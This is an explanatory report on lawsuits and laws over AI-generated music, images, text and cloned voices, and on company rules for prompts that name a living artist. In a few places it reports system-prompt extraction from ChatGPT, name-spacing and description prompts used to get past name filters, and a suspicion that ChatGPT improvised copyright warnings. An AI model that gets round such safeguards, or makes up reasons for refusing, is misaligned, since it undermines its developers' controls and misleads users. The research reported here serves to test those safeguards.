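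Brian McBrearty, a musicologist who testifies as an expert in copyright cases, objects to Saylor's inference. His example in *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It* (2026) is "Johnny B. Goode", which can appear in training data as countless covers, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons, whereas an independent country record might appear only a little. Research on memorization supports his objection. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so evidence about famous works is weak evidence about obscure ones. Such evidence may justify a search for outputs, but Justice will need more to win.

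Hachette replaced the covers that Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had designed for ten books by the novelist Sandra Brown. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*, he alleged that the new covers took his "look and feel", including the author's name in a large sans-serif font. In July 2026, the judge dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity, as Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports.

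Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) found that the original complaint mentioned AI once, as one technique Hachette might have used, although news coverage presented this as an AI case. Hachette says its own designers made the covers. The ruling therefore shows how a judge treats a claim to a layout and a look, whether a person or AI produced them. Santora could still appeal when the ruling came out.

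Text has produced a stronger result for plaintiffs. In a case by Martin and other authors against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein compared a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* with the book. Law360 quotes his view that a careful observer "could easily conclude" that the two are substantially similar, because the summary repeats the plot, characters and themes. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* explains that he contrasted it with summaries of news, which mostly repeat facts that nobody owns. Here too, the judge refused to dismiss the case, and he expressed no view on fair use.

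A pending case may test the "look" argument on generated pictures. EVOX Productions alleges that Stable Diffusion's training data included about 104,000 of its car photographs. In October 2026 Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that EVOX is trying to own white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court had not ruled by mid-October, and PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) gives the hearing date as January 11, 2027.

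### London and Munich

Judges in London and Munich have given final trial rulings, and they disagree about what a model contains. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty withdrew its main claims about training and outputs during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs. The High Court still had to decide whether the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the judge ruled that it was not, because its weights don't store Getty's pictures. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over generated watermarks, and in December 2025 the judge let it appeal on the copyright question.

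A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the society that manages music rights in Germany. GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. OpenAI's appeal was pending in early 2026.

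GEMA has also sued Suno. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reports that a German court ruled in July 2026 that Suno had broken copyright rules. The text of the ruling was not yet public, and Suno could appeal. First-hand reports suggested that the court treated outputs as infringing in Germany if people there could retrieve them.

The two November rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA had output that matched its song lyrics, while the London judge no longer had any output claim to decide. Neither court had to decide whether a song or picture that merely sounds or looks like an artist's work infringes copyright.

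### Does attribution decay refute access?

Access is usually easy to prove against a company that copied a large part of the internet. A defendant could reply that access made no difference. In the MIT article, Gifford suggests that attribution decay bears on whether outputs are derivative works. A defence built on it would go like this:

1. An output can infringe a copyright only if someone copied the work to make it.
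2. An output copies a work only if it would have been different without that work in the training set.
3. In a large training set, removing one work, or everything by one artist, barely changes most outputs.
4. So access to the work made no difference to most outputs, and they infringe nobody's copyright.

The experiments support the third premise for small image generators, but not yet for commercial ones or language models. The second premise is the weak one, because access means an opportunity to copy, and a developer's list of training files proves access whether or not any one file changed the output. In *Andersen*, the judge found that ordinary cases, where plaintiffs infer copying from resemblance, did not help when the defendant had allegedly used the works in training.

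Redundant sources also do not make an output an independent creation. If a library has two copies of an essay and a student copies out one of them, removing either copy beforehand would have changed nothing, but the student has still copied the essay. Indirect copying counts too. Someone who paints a picture from a poster of *A Bigger Splash* has copied Hockney, and if a generator learned the painting from parodies, its version is not an independent creation.

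Decay evidence is more useful to a defendant when the resemblance is modest. The picture that looked like Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo* hardly changed when Dai and Gifford removed all his work, which suggests other landscapes were enough to produce it. A court could reasonably treat that as evidence of a common source. But a modest resemblance would usually fail the substantial-similarity test anyway, so the defence would rarely decide a case. For the evidence to be convincing for a close match, the developer would also have to remove every copy and derivative of the work, retrain the model and show that the match remained.

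Grimmelmann expects attribution to fail for the models that matter, and so concludes from the same research that courts "will need to resort to other methods for assessing copying". The obvious candidates are training records, searches for near-duplicates, users' prompts, and tests of how often a model reproduces the work without being given part of it.

The defence also does not cover the copies that developers make when they collect training data. Those copies are usually exact, so neither causation nor resemblance is in doubt. In *Justice v. Suno*, Suno did not ask Saylor to dismiss the claim over training copies. Developers instead defend these copies as fair use, which permits some unauthorised copying. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing several factors, including harm to the market for the original.

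### Market dilution

In May 2025 the Copyright Office argued that a model can harm authors' markets even if none of its outputs is substantially similar to their work. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, it reasoned, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model trained on. Lawyers call this theory market dilution.

Judge Vince Chhabria endorsed it a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case over Llama's training on books. Llama would not output more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, even when researchers tried to force it. Chhabria wrote that its outputs could still be similar enough in subject or genre to take sales from those books, and that the number of such outputs made this a serious threat. Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had not produced adequate evidence of such harm. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case,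 but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* stresses that the ruling does not declare Meta's training lawful in general.

Judge William Alsup, of the same court, rejected the theory that month in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He wrote that even an "explosion of competing works" is not the kind of displacement that concerns copyright law. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) objects that no earlier court had rejected fair use on such speculative grounds, and that the theory avoids the question of substantial similarity.

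Geddes sees the start of a new, lower standard, "substitutive similarity", under which a work could infringe because it competes with another. She reads Chhabria as requiring less resemblance as the number of competing works rises. That reading goes further than the ruling, which says that the competing works might not themselves infringe. The exact copy that Meta made for training may be unlawful, and the competition counts against Meta's defense.

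Under this theory, a developer could lose a fair use defence even if every output was a true blend. The theory also protects authors unevenly. A romance novelist whose books were never in the training set would lose sales to the same generated novels but would have no claim, because nobody had copied her books.

Evidence about readers will matter a great deal. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers preferred excerpts from fine-tuned models. That is closer to the evidence of market harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked, but the readers in the study were not buying anything.

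Higher courts have not settled the matter, and Law360's *IP Notebook* still called the theory unsettled in autumn 2026. *Kadrey* continues with further pleading and discovery, according to the National Law Review. A judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* on July 20, 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

### A right to credit

Geddes accepts that artists are losing work to imitations but thinks copyright is the wrong remedy. She cites the illustrator Tomer Hanuka, who in 2023 found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name. She proposes that Congress create an attribution right specific to AI. It could, for example, require developers to disclose copyrighted training data in each output's metadata, the information stored with the file. Buyers who liked a picture could then find the artists behind its style, and others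 would remain free to work in that style.

The proposal separates credit from infringement, which suits cases like Jamal's, where an artist's contribution is real but hard to measure. But it is difficult to decide whose names go in the file. A complete list for Stable Diffusion would have billions of entries and be the same for every picture, while a short list would need a reliable way to rank contributors, and the best current methods often select different training images for the same output.

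Credit is easier to assign when a prompt names the artist. If a user asks for a harbour "by Ines", the service can credit her without estimating influence. But the wording of the credit would matter, because Hanuka complained that his name was attached to pictures he had not made. The label would have to say that a machine made the picture in imitation of Ines, or buyers could think she painted it.

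## Likeness and voice: how the law decides who has been taken

If a truck advertisement uses what sounds like a singer's voice without her agreement, crediting her would do little to help. Her claim falls under the right of publicity, which in the United States is mostly state law and varies by state. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant used her identity for commercial gain without her consent, and that this harmed her. Whether the defendant used her identity depends on whether people would recognise her, and the defendant need not have copied any recording or photograph of her.

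### Two singers, a robot and a lookalike

In the 1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a Ford commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence for the song itself, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for about ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture, but people who knew her singing thought they were hearing her.

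In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Bette Midler could sue over a commercial in which another singer, Ula Hedwig, imitated her voice. Copyright didn't help Midler because a voice can't be copyrighted. California's publicity statute didn't help either, because it protects a person's actual voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court instead allowed the claim under California's judge-made law, writing that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face". It limited this claim to cases where a seller deliberately imitates the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the advertising agency.

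Tom Waits refuses on principle to do commercials. The makers of a radio commercial for Doritos modelled it on "Step Right Up", his 1976 song mocking sales patter, and hired a singer who had been performing Waits's songs for years. Waits sued, and in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the Ninth Circuit upheld most of an award of about $2.5 million, including $2 million in punitive damages.

The defendants complained that the jury had penalised them for borrowing a style. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the trial judge had told the jurors that Waits could win only if people familiar with his voice heard the commercial and believed he was singing. By this standard, a growling blues song that only reminds listeners of Waits takes his style but not his likeness.

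The same court applied a looser standard to Vanna White, who turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. A Samsung advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a similar game board. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, and the court found that it was not her "likeness" under the statute. But in *White v. Samsung* (1992) it held that the judge-made right covers any means of evoking a person's identity. No single detail identified White, but together they left little doubt about whom Samsung meant. The court sent her claim to a jury, which awarded her $403,000.

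Judge Alex Kozinski objected that if celebrities had a right to stop others from reminding the public of them, they would own too much of the common culture. Judge Arthur Alarcón thought the advertisement had copied White's job, since any woman in an evening gown turning letters would have matched the robot. Both objections would apply to a generated song that evokes a musician through instrument and genre.

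Christian Dior's advertisements showed Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who strongly resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, as a guest at an imaginary wedding. New York law protected a person's "portrait or picture", and Reynolds argued that nobody could stop her from using her own face. The judge in *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984) ruled that a picture the public would take for Onassis counts as her portrait. Reynolds could still use the resemblance at parties and on television, but not in advertisements that passed her off as Onassis.

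### Whose recognition counts

The singers in these cases had to be famous because the advertisers wanted to exploit their fame. Someone few people would recognise may do better with a different claim, such as libel, which concerns false and damaging statements. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California court considered a novel, *Touching*, whose author had attended nude group-therapy sessions run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim. Bindrim sued for libel because the novel's therapist, Simon Herford, behaved much worse than he did. Herford was a psychiatrist with long white hair, while Bindrim was a psychologist with short hair.

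The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim behaving as described. It found enough evidence for the jury to think so, mainly because scenes in the novel resembled tape recordings of Bindrim's sessions. The witnesses who identified him already knew him or his methods, but libel requires only that one person other than the plaintiff make the connection. A dissenting judge argued that the therapist and the character shared little except a method of therapy, and that nobody owns such a method.

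A chatbot that invents a corrupt surgeon could therefore defame a real one without using his name, if his colleagues recognised him from details such as the operating theatre. But the novelist in *Bindrim* knew whom she was writing about, and a case in which a program produced the same details by chance would be much harder.

Publicity laws also differ on how well known a plaintiff must be. New York's statute protects any living person, whereas *Midler* requires a widely known voice. The librarian whose face appears by chance on a clinic's leaflet would fail the *Midler* test. Her obscurity would not defeat a claim under New York's statute, but she would still have to persuade a court that a picture nobody based on her is her portrait.

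The blind listening test of "Paper Bell" would be stronger evidence in court with a control song. Suppose 55 of 100 listeners name Isbell, but so do 40 of another 100 who hear a song that the same service made from the prompt "Americana, fingerpicked acoustic guitar". The 15-point difference is a better estimate than the full 55 percent of how many listeners recognised something particular to him.

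### The name as a "retrieval key"

Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed their class action against Suno in Boston on August 31, 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide, it contains 17 counts under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act and the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. The plaintiffs want damages, Suno's profits from the alleged conduct, and an order to stop it.

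The *Class Action Complaint* argues that Suno paired recordings with musicians' names during training, so its model now holds a set of identifying attributes for each musician. The name is a "retrieval key" that brings those attributes out. On this theory, Suno uses a musician's identity when it builds and sells the system, before any customer types anything. The complaint contrasts this with ordinary advertising, which presents a celebrity to the public, whereas Suno lets customers call up the celebrity when they want one.

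The theory needs a limit, because Spotify also responds to musicians' names. The plaintiffs accept that a service may use a name to help people find the musician's own recordings. They object to Suno because the name leads to music made by Suno's model, and the musician gets nothing.

They support this with dozens of experiments in which they typed in only a name. The songs vary widely as evidence of recognition. "Guy Forsyth" produced a swampy blues-rock song, which Suno titled "Guy Forsyth". "Ed Calle" produced two Latin jazz songs, both titled "Ed Calle", with a picture of a saxophone among palm trees (Calle lives in Florida). Listeners may not connect the playing with either man, but the title identifies him. These examples resemble an ordinary claim about unauthorised use of a name more than "Paper Bell" does. Suno can answer that the customer supplied the name.

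Other pairs of songs test whether the name adds anything beyond a genre. Common and Chief Keef are both rappers from Chicago. The plaintiffs entered Common's legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, and got reflective hip-hop with soul samples. When they entered Chief Keef's name with spaces between the letters, they got a harsher, bleaker song in the style of drill, which he helped to popularise. The system evidently does more than link each name to a city. But drill is itself a genre, so a system that turned each name into a good genre description would produce much the same result.

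The example closest to *Midler* also involves Ford. Entering "The Chicks", the name of a country trio, produced a song called "Feather Count" with a fiddle and layered female harmonies. The plaintiffs saved its vocals with a Suno feature for reusing voices, typed in "Have you driven a Ford lately", and got two short versions of Ford's jingle. For the Midler commercial, Ford's agency had to find and rehearse Ula Hedwig. A Suno customer could make this one in a few minutes. If listeners believed the Chicks were singing it, the case would be close to Midler's. The plaintiffs have published no evidence that listeners believe this, and they chose the examples and wrote the comparisons themselves.

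The plaintiffs also concede that some outputs fall short of the musician's real talent. That hurts them under the instruction in *Waits*, which required listeners to believe they were hearing him, but much less under *White*, where everyone knew they were looking at a robot. The plaintiffs cite *White* for this reason. They also need it because several of them are known for their playing. Calle's saxophone doesn't sound like his speaking voice, so his claim depends on a court accepting that a way of playing can identify a person.

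In the count under the Illinois biometric law, the plaintiffs allege that Suno measured and stored characteristics of singers' voices, such as pitch contours and breath dynamics, and that these amount to "voiceprints", which a company may not collect without written consent. This claim depends on whether Suno stored voiceprints, not on whether any generated song sounds like a particular singer.

### Suno's defences

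On November 3, 2026, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues, among other things, that the user writes the prompt, according to the newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The older cases do differ on this point, because there the advertiser chose whom to imitate. The plaintiffs reply that a customer can retrieve only what Suno has built into the product. A piano seller is not responsible for the songs people play, but a piano does not respond to a singer's name. Whether Suno is more like the piano seller or the advertiser is still an open legal question. FindLaw noted after the filing that no court had decided whether these state laws apply to AI training and generated music.

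Suno also argues that an artist's name is a common shorthand for a kind of music. Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that the company's lawyers compare a prompt to a studio producer's request for more of a "Jason Isbell vibe". The lawyers also repeat Suno's claim that it replaces artists' names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock".

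Suno's records should show whether this is true, and the plaintiffs could ask for them in discovery. If the model received only three broad tags, whatever the song shares with Duran Duran it should also share with hundreds of other bands. Longer descriptions are less innocent. Suppose a catalogue has 100,000 singers, and a description lists five unrelated features that one singer in ten has. The expected number of singers who fit all five is

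100,000 × (1/10)⁵ = 1

With only two features, it would be 1,000. The service described one Tom Waits output as having "half-sung, half-growled" male vocals and a "carnival-after-closing" feel, which is much more specific than "blues rock".

The company is right that nobody owns a style, and the plaintiffs agree. The parties disagree about whether the songs copy only a style or a particular performer. *Waits* gives a workable test for vocals, since a jury can decide whether listeners took the voice for the real singer's. There is no comparable rule for a fiddle part.

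Suno argues that the First Amendment protects naming a musician to describe a sound. California's courts already have a test for conflicts between free expression and publicity rights. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the state's supreme court asked whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or its "very sum and substance". It ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges. Two years later it ruled for a comic book with villainous half-worm brothers called Johnny and Edgar Autumn, whom the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter recognised as themselves. A lower court later ruled against the makers of a video game because its realistic avatars of the band No Doubt performed songs, as the band itself does.

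This test comes closer than most legal rules to distinguishing a copy from a blend. A song with new words and a new tune is arguably as original as the comic book. But a generated Isbell who sings Americana does exactly what Isbell does, just as the No Doubt avatars did what the band does. The result could differ from song to song, which would make it awkward to decide the question for a whole class of musicians at once.

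Suno also argues that federal copyright law overrides these claims, because Congress chose not to protect style and the states can't build a "shadow state law IP regime" around that choice. Copyright law does expressly let anyone make a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless allowed Midler's claim, reasoning that a voice can't be copyrighted. In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the same court rejected a singer's publicity claim over a sample of her own recording in a Jennifer Lopez song. Sony had a licence for the recording, and the court held that her claim was an attempt to control a copyrighted work.

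Under the two rulings, a singer may be better placed to stop an imitation of her voice than a licensed use of her real voice. This helps the plaintiffs as long as they complain about imitation, but it would hurt them if they had to rely on the use of their recordings in training, which looks more like a copyright complaint.

### The amended complaint

The plaintiffs amended their complaint on November 24. That was the last day they could do so without Suno's consent or the court's permission, according to *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (송, 2026). Suno had pointed out that none of the four original plaintiffs lived in Illinois or represented a dead musician. The 16 new plaintiffs include Ike Reilly, who lives in Illinois and recorded vocals there, and the widows of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore.

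The new complaint also covers v6, a model that Suno released in September and says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs re-entered every musician's name from the original complaint and say v6 responded to all of them. "Emily Strayer", the name of the Chicks' banjo player, produced a song with a rolling banjo. "Willie Colon", typed without the accent, produced trombone-heavy salsa, and some of the lyrics contained his name with the accent restored.

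The v6 results matter for the retrieval-key theory because, if Suno's account of v6 is right, it probably did not train the model on the Chicks' albums. The Chicks made those albums for labels that belong to Sony, which is suing Suno. The banjo could come from text that says what Strayer plays. That would weaken the claim that her identity entered the model through her recordings, but it would not settle the publicity claim, because Samsung hadn't used any recording or photograph of Vanna White either. For musicians whose labels did license their work to Suno, the plaintiffs argue that a label can license a recording but not the performer's identity. Under Suno's agreement with Warner Music Group, artists opt in before Suno uses their names and voices, which supports that distinction.

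On November 25, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint", The Tokyo Ticker reports. The plaintiffs had filed that complaint the day before, replacing the one Suno had asked her to dismiss. She has not ruled on any of Suno's arguments, and the company can make them again against the new complaint, so the denial was not the win for the musicians that some headlines suggested. Houghton reports that Suno considers the claims baseless.

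A newer set of copyright suits involves Elvis Presley's music. Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reported in November that groups with the music rights to Presley's and Eminem's tracks had sued Suno. They will have to prove that Suno copied songs or recordings, as in *Justice v. Suno*. A claim that a generated baritone makes people think of Presley would belong to whoever holds the rights to his identity, which can be a different company. Tennessee made those rights inheritable by statute in 1984, after years of litigation over his name and image.

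### Voices that may be generic, or somebody else's

A company accused of taking a voice may say that it sounds like many people, or that it belongs to a different person. OpenAI gave the second answer in May 2024, after it demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to provide a voice the previous September, that she had declined, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her".

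OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before Altman contacted Johansson, and it withdrew the voice. The Washington Post examined recordings and documents that supported this account. NPR then asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. The remaining 2% is about 12 actresses, and by some measures Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell were closer to Sky than Johansson was, so a high similarity score can't show whose voice the public heard.

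Johansson did not sue, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI unlawfully imitated her voice. Under *Midler* she would have had to prove deliberate imitation. The actress behind Sky used her natural speaking voice, and OpenAI hired her before it approached Johansson, which is good evidence against that. Altman's post is evidence that OpenAI wanted people to think of the film *Her*. *Onassis* suggests that a lookalike's consent is no defence if the advertiser presents her as the celebrity. Without the approaches to Johansson and the post, a claim would have had little support beyond the resemblance, and the actress has a right to earn a living with her own voice.

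The defence is much weaker when the company built the voice from the plaintiff's recordings. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to buyers who worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. The actors say the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Lehrman later heard what he believed was his own voice on a podcast he had never recorded. The actors say Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

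In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (July 2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed two voice actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a recording doesn't cover new speech in the same voice. But he allowed their claims under New York's publicity statute to continue, holding that a digital clone can count as a person's voice. Neither actor was a celebrity. Lovo had given the clones invented names, but this didn't defeat the claims, because a voice can identify someone under any name. Lovo can still contest the facts.

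The Beijing Internet Court reached a final decision in a similar case in April 2024. A voice actress surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave some of the recordings to a software company. The software company used them to make a text-to-speech voice that other businesses sold. China's Civil Code protects voices in the same way as portraits. The court held that this protection extends to a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can link it to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. Yin won an apology and 250,000 yuan, then about $35,000. The court also held that the media company's copyright in the recordings did not entitle it to let anyone clone her voice. Isbell's lawyers are making the same argument about record labels.

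On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court ruled against Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime voice actor who had asked it to make TikTok's operator remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. The court refused because the videos and the account that posted them, which had over 200,000 followers, were already gone. It did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. But it called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", and said that, as a general rule, using someone's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights. The Tokyo Ticker cites two news organisations that describe this as a first for Japan.

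Tsuda is in a better position for the next case than his defeat suggests. But the court did not have to decide how close a clone must be, or how to answer a defendant who insists that the voice is just an ordinary deep male voice. The Beijing test is the most useful answer available. If listeners in the trade reliably name one actor when they hear the clip, the voice is not generic, however many people's voices were in the training data. If they name six actors about equally often, the defence is a good one.

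A company that licensed one actress can also support the defence with her contract and recordings, as OpenAI offered to do in part. The developer of a music generator trained on millions of singers has no such person to point to and can only argue that the voice is a blend. But a blend that gives one singer a large weight can sound almost exactly like that singer.

### What the statutes require

Lawmakers have started to write rules for synthetic voices and faces. These differ in whom they protect and in how close an imitation must be:

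| Law or proposal | Who can claim | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California judge-made law | People with a recognisable identity; for sound-alikes, professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices | Deliberate imitation of a voice, or an advertisement that evokes the person |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Any individual, and heirs | A voice, actual or simulated, that is "readily identifiable and attributable" to that individual |
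| New York Civil Rights Law | Any living person | Name, portrait, picture or voice used in advertising or trade |
| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Any individual, and heirs for up to 70 years | A "highly realistic" digital version that people can readily identify |
| Denmark's proposal | Anyone, until 50 years after death | A realistic digital imitation of appearance or voice |
| Japan's 2026 guidance | People whose voice attracts customers | Commercial use of a recognisable voice |

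Tennessee's act, in force since July 2024, expressly covers simulated voices, which the court in Midler found that California's statute did not. It also makes companies liable for a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission, such as a website that sells celebrity voice clones. Suno has a good argument that its primary purpose is to make new songs, so musicians in Tennessee probably have to rely on the act's ordinary ban on using someone's identity against it.

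New York covers living and dead people under separate provisions. A section that took effect in 2021 protects performers for 40 years after their death, and the state strengthened the consent rules for them in December 2025. The main provision for living people dates from 1903. In *Onassis* and *Lehrman*, judges extended it to lookalikes and voice clones without waiting for an amendment.

The NO FAKES bill would create the first national right against digital replicas. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The bill requires a much closer resemblance than *White* does. A computer-generated Isbell whom listeners mistook for him would qualify, but a robot in a wig would not, and neither would a saxophone solo in Calle's manner, because the bill covers only voice and visual likeness. A company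 would also be liable only if it knew it was dealing with an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. The librarian would therefore have no claim under the bill when the leaflet first appeared. If she complained with a photograph of herself and the clinic kept printing the leaflet, her position might improve, although she would still have to show that an accidental double is a replica of her.

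Denmark's government proposed in 2025 adding protection against realistic digital imitations to the country's copyright law, with a planned start date of March 31, 2026. The right would belong to everyone, so a schoolteacher could have a fake video of herself taken down without proving that her face has commercial value. Parody and satire would remain lawful. Like the American bill, the proposal covers imitations that could pass for the real person, and it would not protect artistic style.

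Japan has no statute that gives people a right in their voices. Its publicity right comes from a 2012 Supreme Court ruling on names and portraits. In the summer of 2026, non-binding guidance from a Ministry of Justice study group treated voices as covered too. According to The Tokyo Ticker, the Japan Actors' Union took a draft of the guidance to mean that a character's name can be enough to point to the actor who voices the part, and that labelling a clip "AI" or "unofficial" does not make it lawful. The economy ministry has explained how unfair-competition law could apply to cloned voices, using the example of an alarm clock that speaks in someone's voice. In October the broadcaster NHK reported that the ministry was considering adding the word "voice" to that law.

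The union's point about characters creates a problem for image and voice services that block only real people's names. A customer who asks for an anime hero's voice has not named a real person, but fans may recognize a particular actor in the result. The studio's permission to use the character would not cover the actor's voice.

New York also regulates advertisements with artificial performers who don't resemble any real one. Since June 2026, advertisers there must disclose when they use a "synthetic performer", which the law defines as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer but "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". This includes a true blend of many people. If viewers recognise somebody in the blend, disclosure is not enough, and the advertiser may need that person's consent.

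## How assistants should answer requests for the style of a living person

Most of these laws apply once somebody has published or sold an imitation. A company that runs an AI assistant has to decide how to respond earlier, when a user types a request, often without knowing what the user will do with the result. Companies' rules for these requests treat pictures, text and voices very differently.

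### Company rules by medium

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule on images. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT that March, the company acknowledged that a prompt with an artist's name can produce images that resemble the artist's work. It took what it called a conservative approach and added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the company had described the same refusal in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) for an earlier generator. ChatGPT's instructions for that generator, which users got it to reveal in 2023, also told it to replace the name of any artist or studio with work from after 1912 with three adjectives, an art movement and a medium.

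By 2025 OpenAI no longer applied the rule to studios. Within days of the new generator's launch, users were turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*, and OpenAI's chief executive did the same to his profile picture. OpenAI said it still blocked the style of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. It said it allowed studio styles to enable creative fan work, The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports. When The Decoder's staff tried Ghibli requests, some produced a picture and others a copyright warning. The staff suspected that the language model had improvised the warnings.

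The distinction between a person and a studio is hard to defend in this case, because much of Ghibli's look comes from its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was 84 at the time. A user could get close to a living artist's style by naming his company, while the filter protected an illustrator who worked alone under her own name.

American law usually lets people imitate a style but gives them some control over their own likeness. In 2025, OpenAI did roughly the reverse, blocking living artists' styles by default but letting users generate pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out.

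OpenAI's more recent documents, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), do not mention artists' styles. They focus on topics such as sexual content, violence and deepfakes, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the 2025 rule still applies.

For text, the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires the assistant to respect creators and their rights. In its examples, the assistant should refuse to provide a song's full lyrics or help a user get past a newspaper's paywall. Neither example concerns style, and chatbots routinely write poems in the style of living poets.

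OpenAI is strictest about speech. When it launched GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it limited the model to a few preset voices and added a program to stop the output if the voice drifted from them. Under the Model Spec, a user can ask for a realistic Italian accent, but the limit to preset voices rules out imitating a named actor's voice.

Other companies' rules appear in documents such as Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Google's February 2026 announcement of music generation in Gemini, and Adobe's conditions for selling through its stock library.

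| Company | Medium | What happens when a request names a living person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pictures | Refuses an individual living artist's style; allows a studio's (2025 rule) |
| OpenAI | Speech | Uses only preset voices |
| Anthropic | Text | Has no ban on style; Claude should not help infringe creators' rights, but analysis, short quotation and parody can be legitimate |
| Google | Music | Treats the name as broad inspiration for a similar style or mood, and checks the output against existing content |
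| Midjourney | Pictures | Has long accepted artists' names |
| Adobe | Stock pictures | Bars contributors from selling AI pictures made with prompts that name other artists |
| Suno | Music | Says it replaces the name with a musical description |
| Udio | Music | Replaced the name with a description; has since agreed with record companies to build a licensed service |

Adobe's condition applies when someone offers a picture for sale, so it doesn't restrict private experiments. But it depends on the seller's honesty, since a buyer can't see the prompt.

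The difference in how text and pictures are treated may reflect habit as much as reasoning. Writers have always produced pastiche, and a poem in someone's manner rarely takes a commission away from that poet, whereas a client can print a generated illustration the same day instead of hiring the artist. But the experiment in which fine-tuned models imitated novelists better than trained writers did suggests that generated text is becoming a similar threat, and that a rule based on the medium will become outdated.

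### Whether blocking a name prevents an imitation

A name can concentrate a model's output on one person, so blocking names removes the easiest way to get an imitation, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned. In 2024 Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues gave image and video generators descriptions of famous cartoon and video-game characters without their names. The generators often drew the characters anyway, and two generic words were enough for one character. The team also tested prompt rewriting, OpenAI's 2023 method of replacing a name with a description. It was not a sufficient safeguard alone, and it worked better when the generator also received a list of things to avoid.

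Characters are harder for a name filter to block than most artists' styles. A generator has been trained on thousands of pictures of the same plump figure in the same hat, so a short description can produce him without his name. An illustrator's style is spread over many different subjects, and few short descriptions point specifically to her work. The study shows that a name filter can fail, but it probably overstates how often this happens with a working artist.

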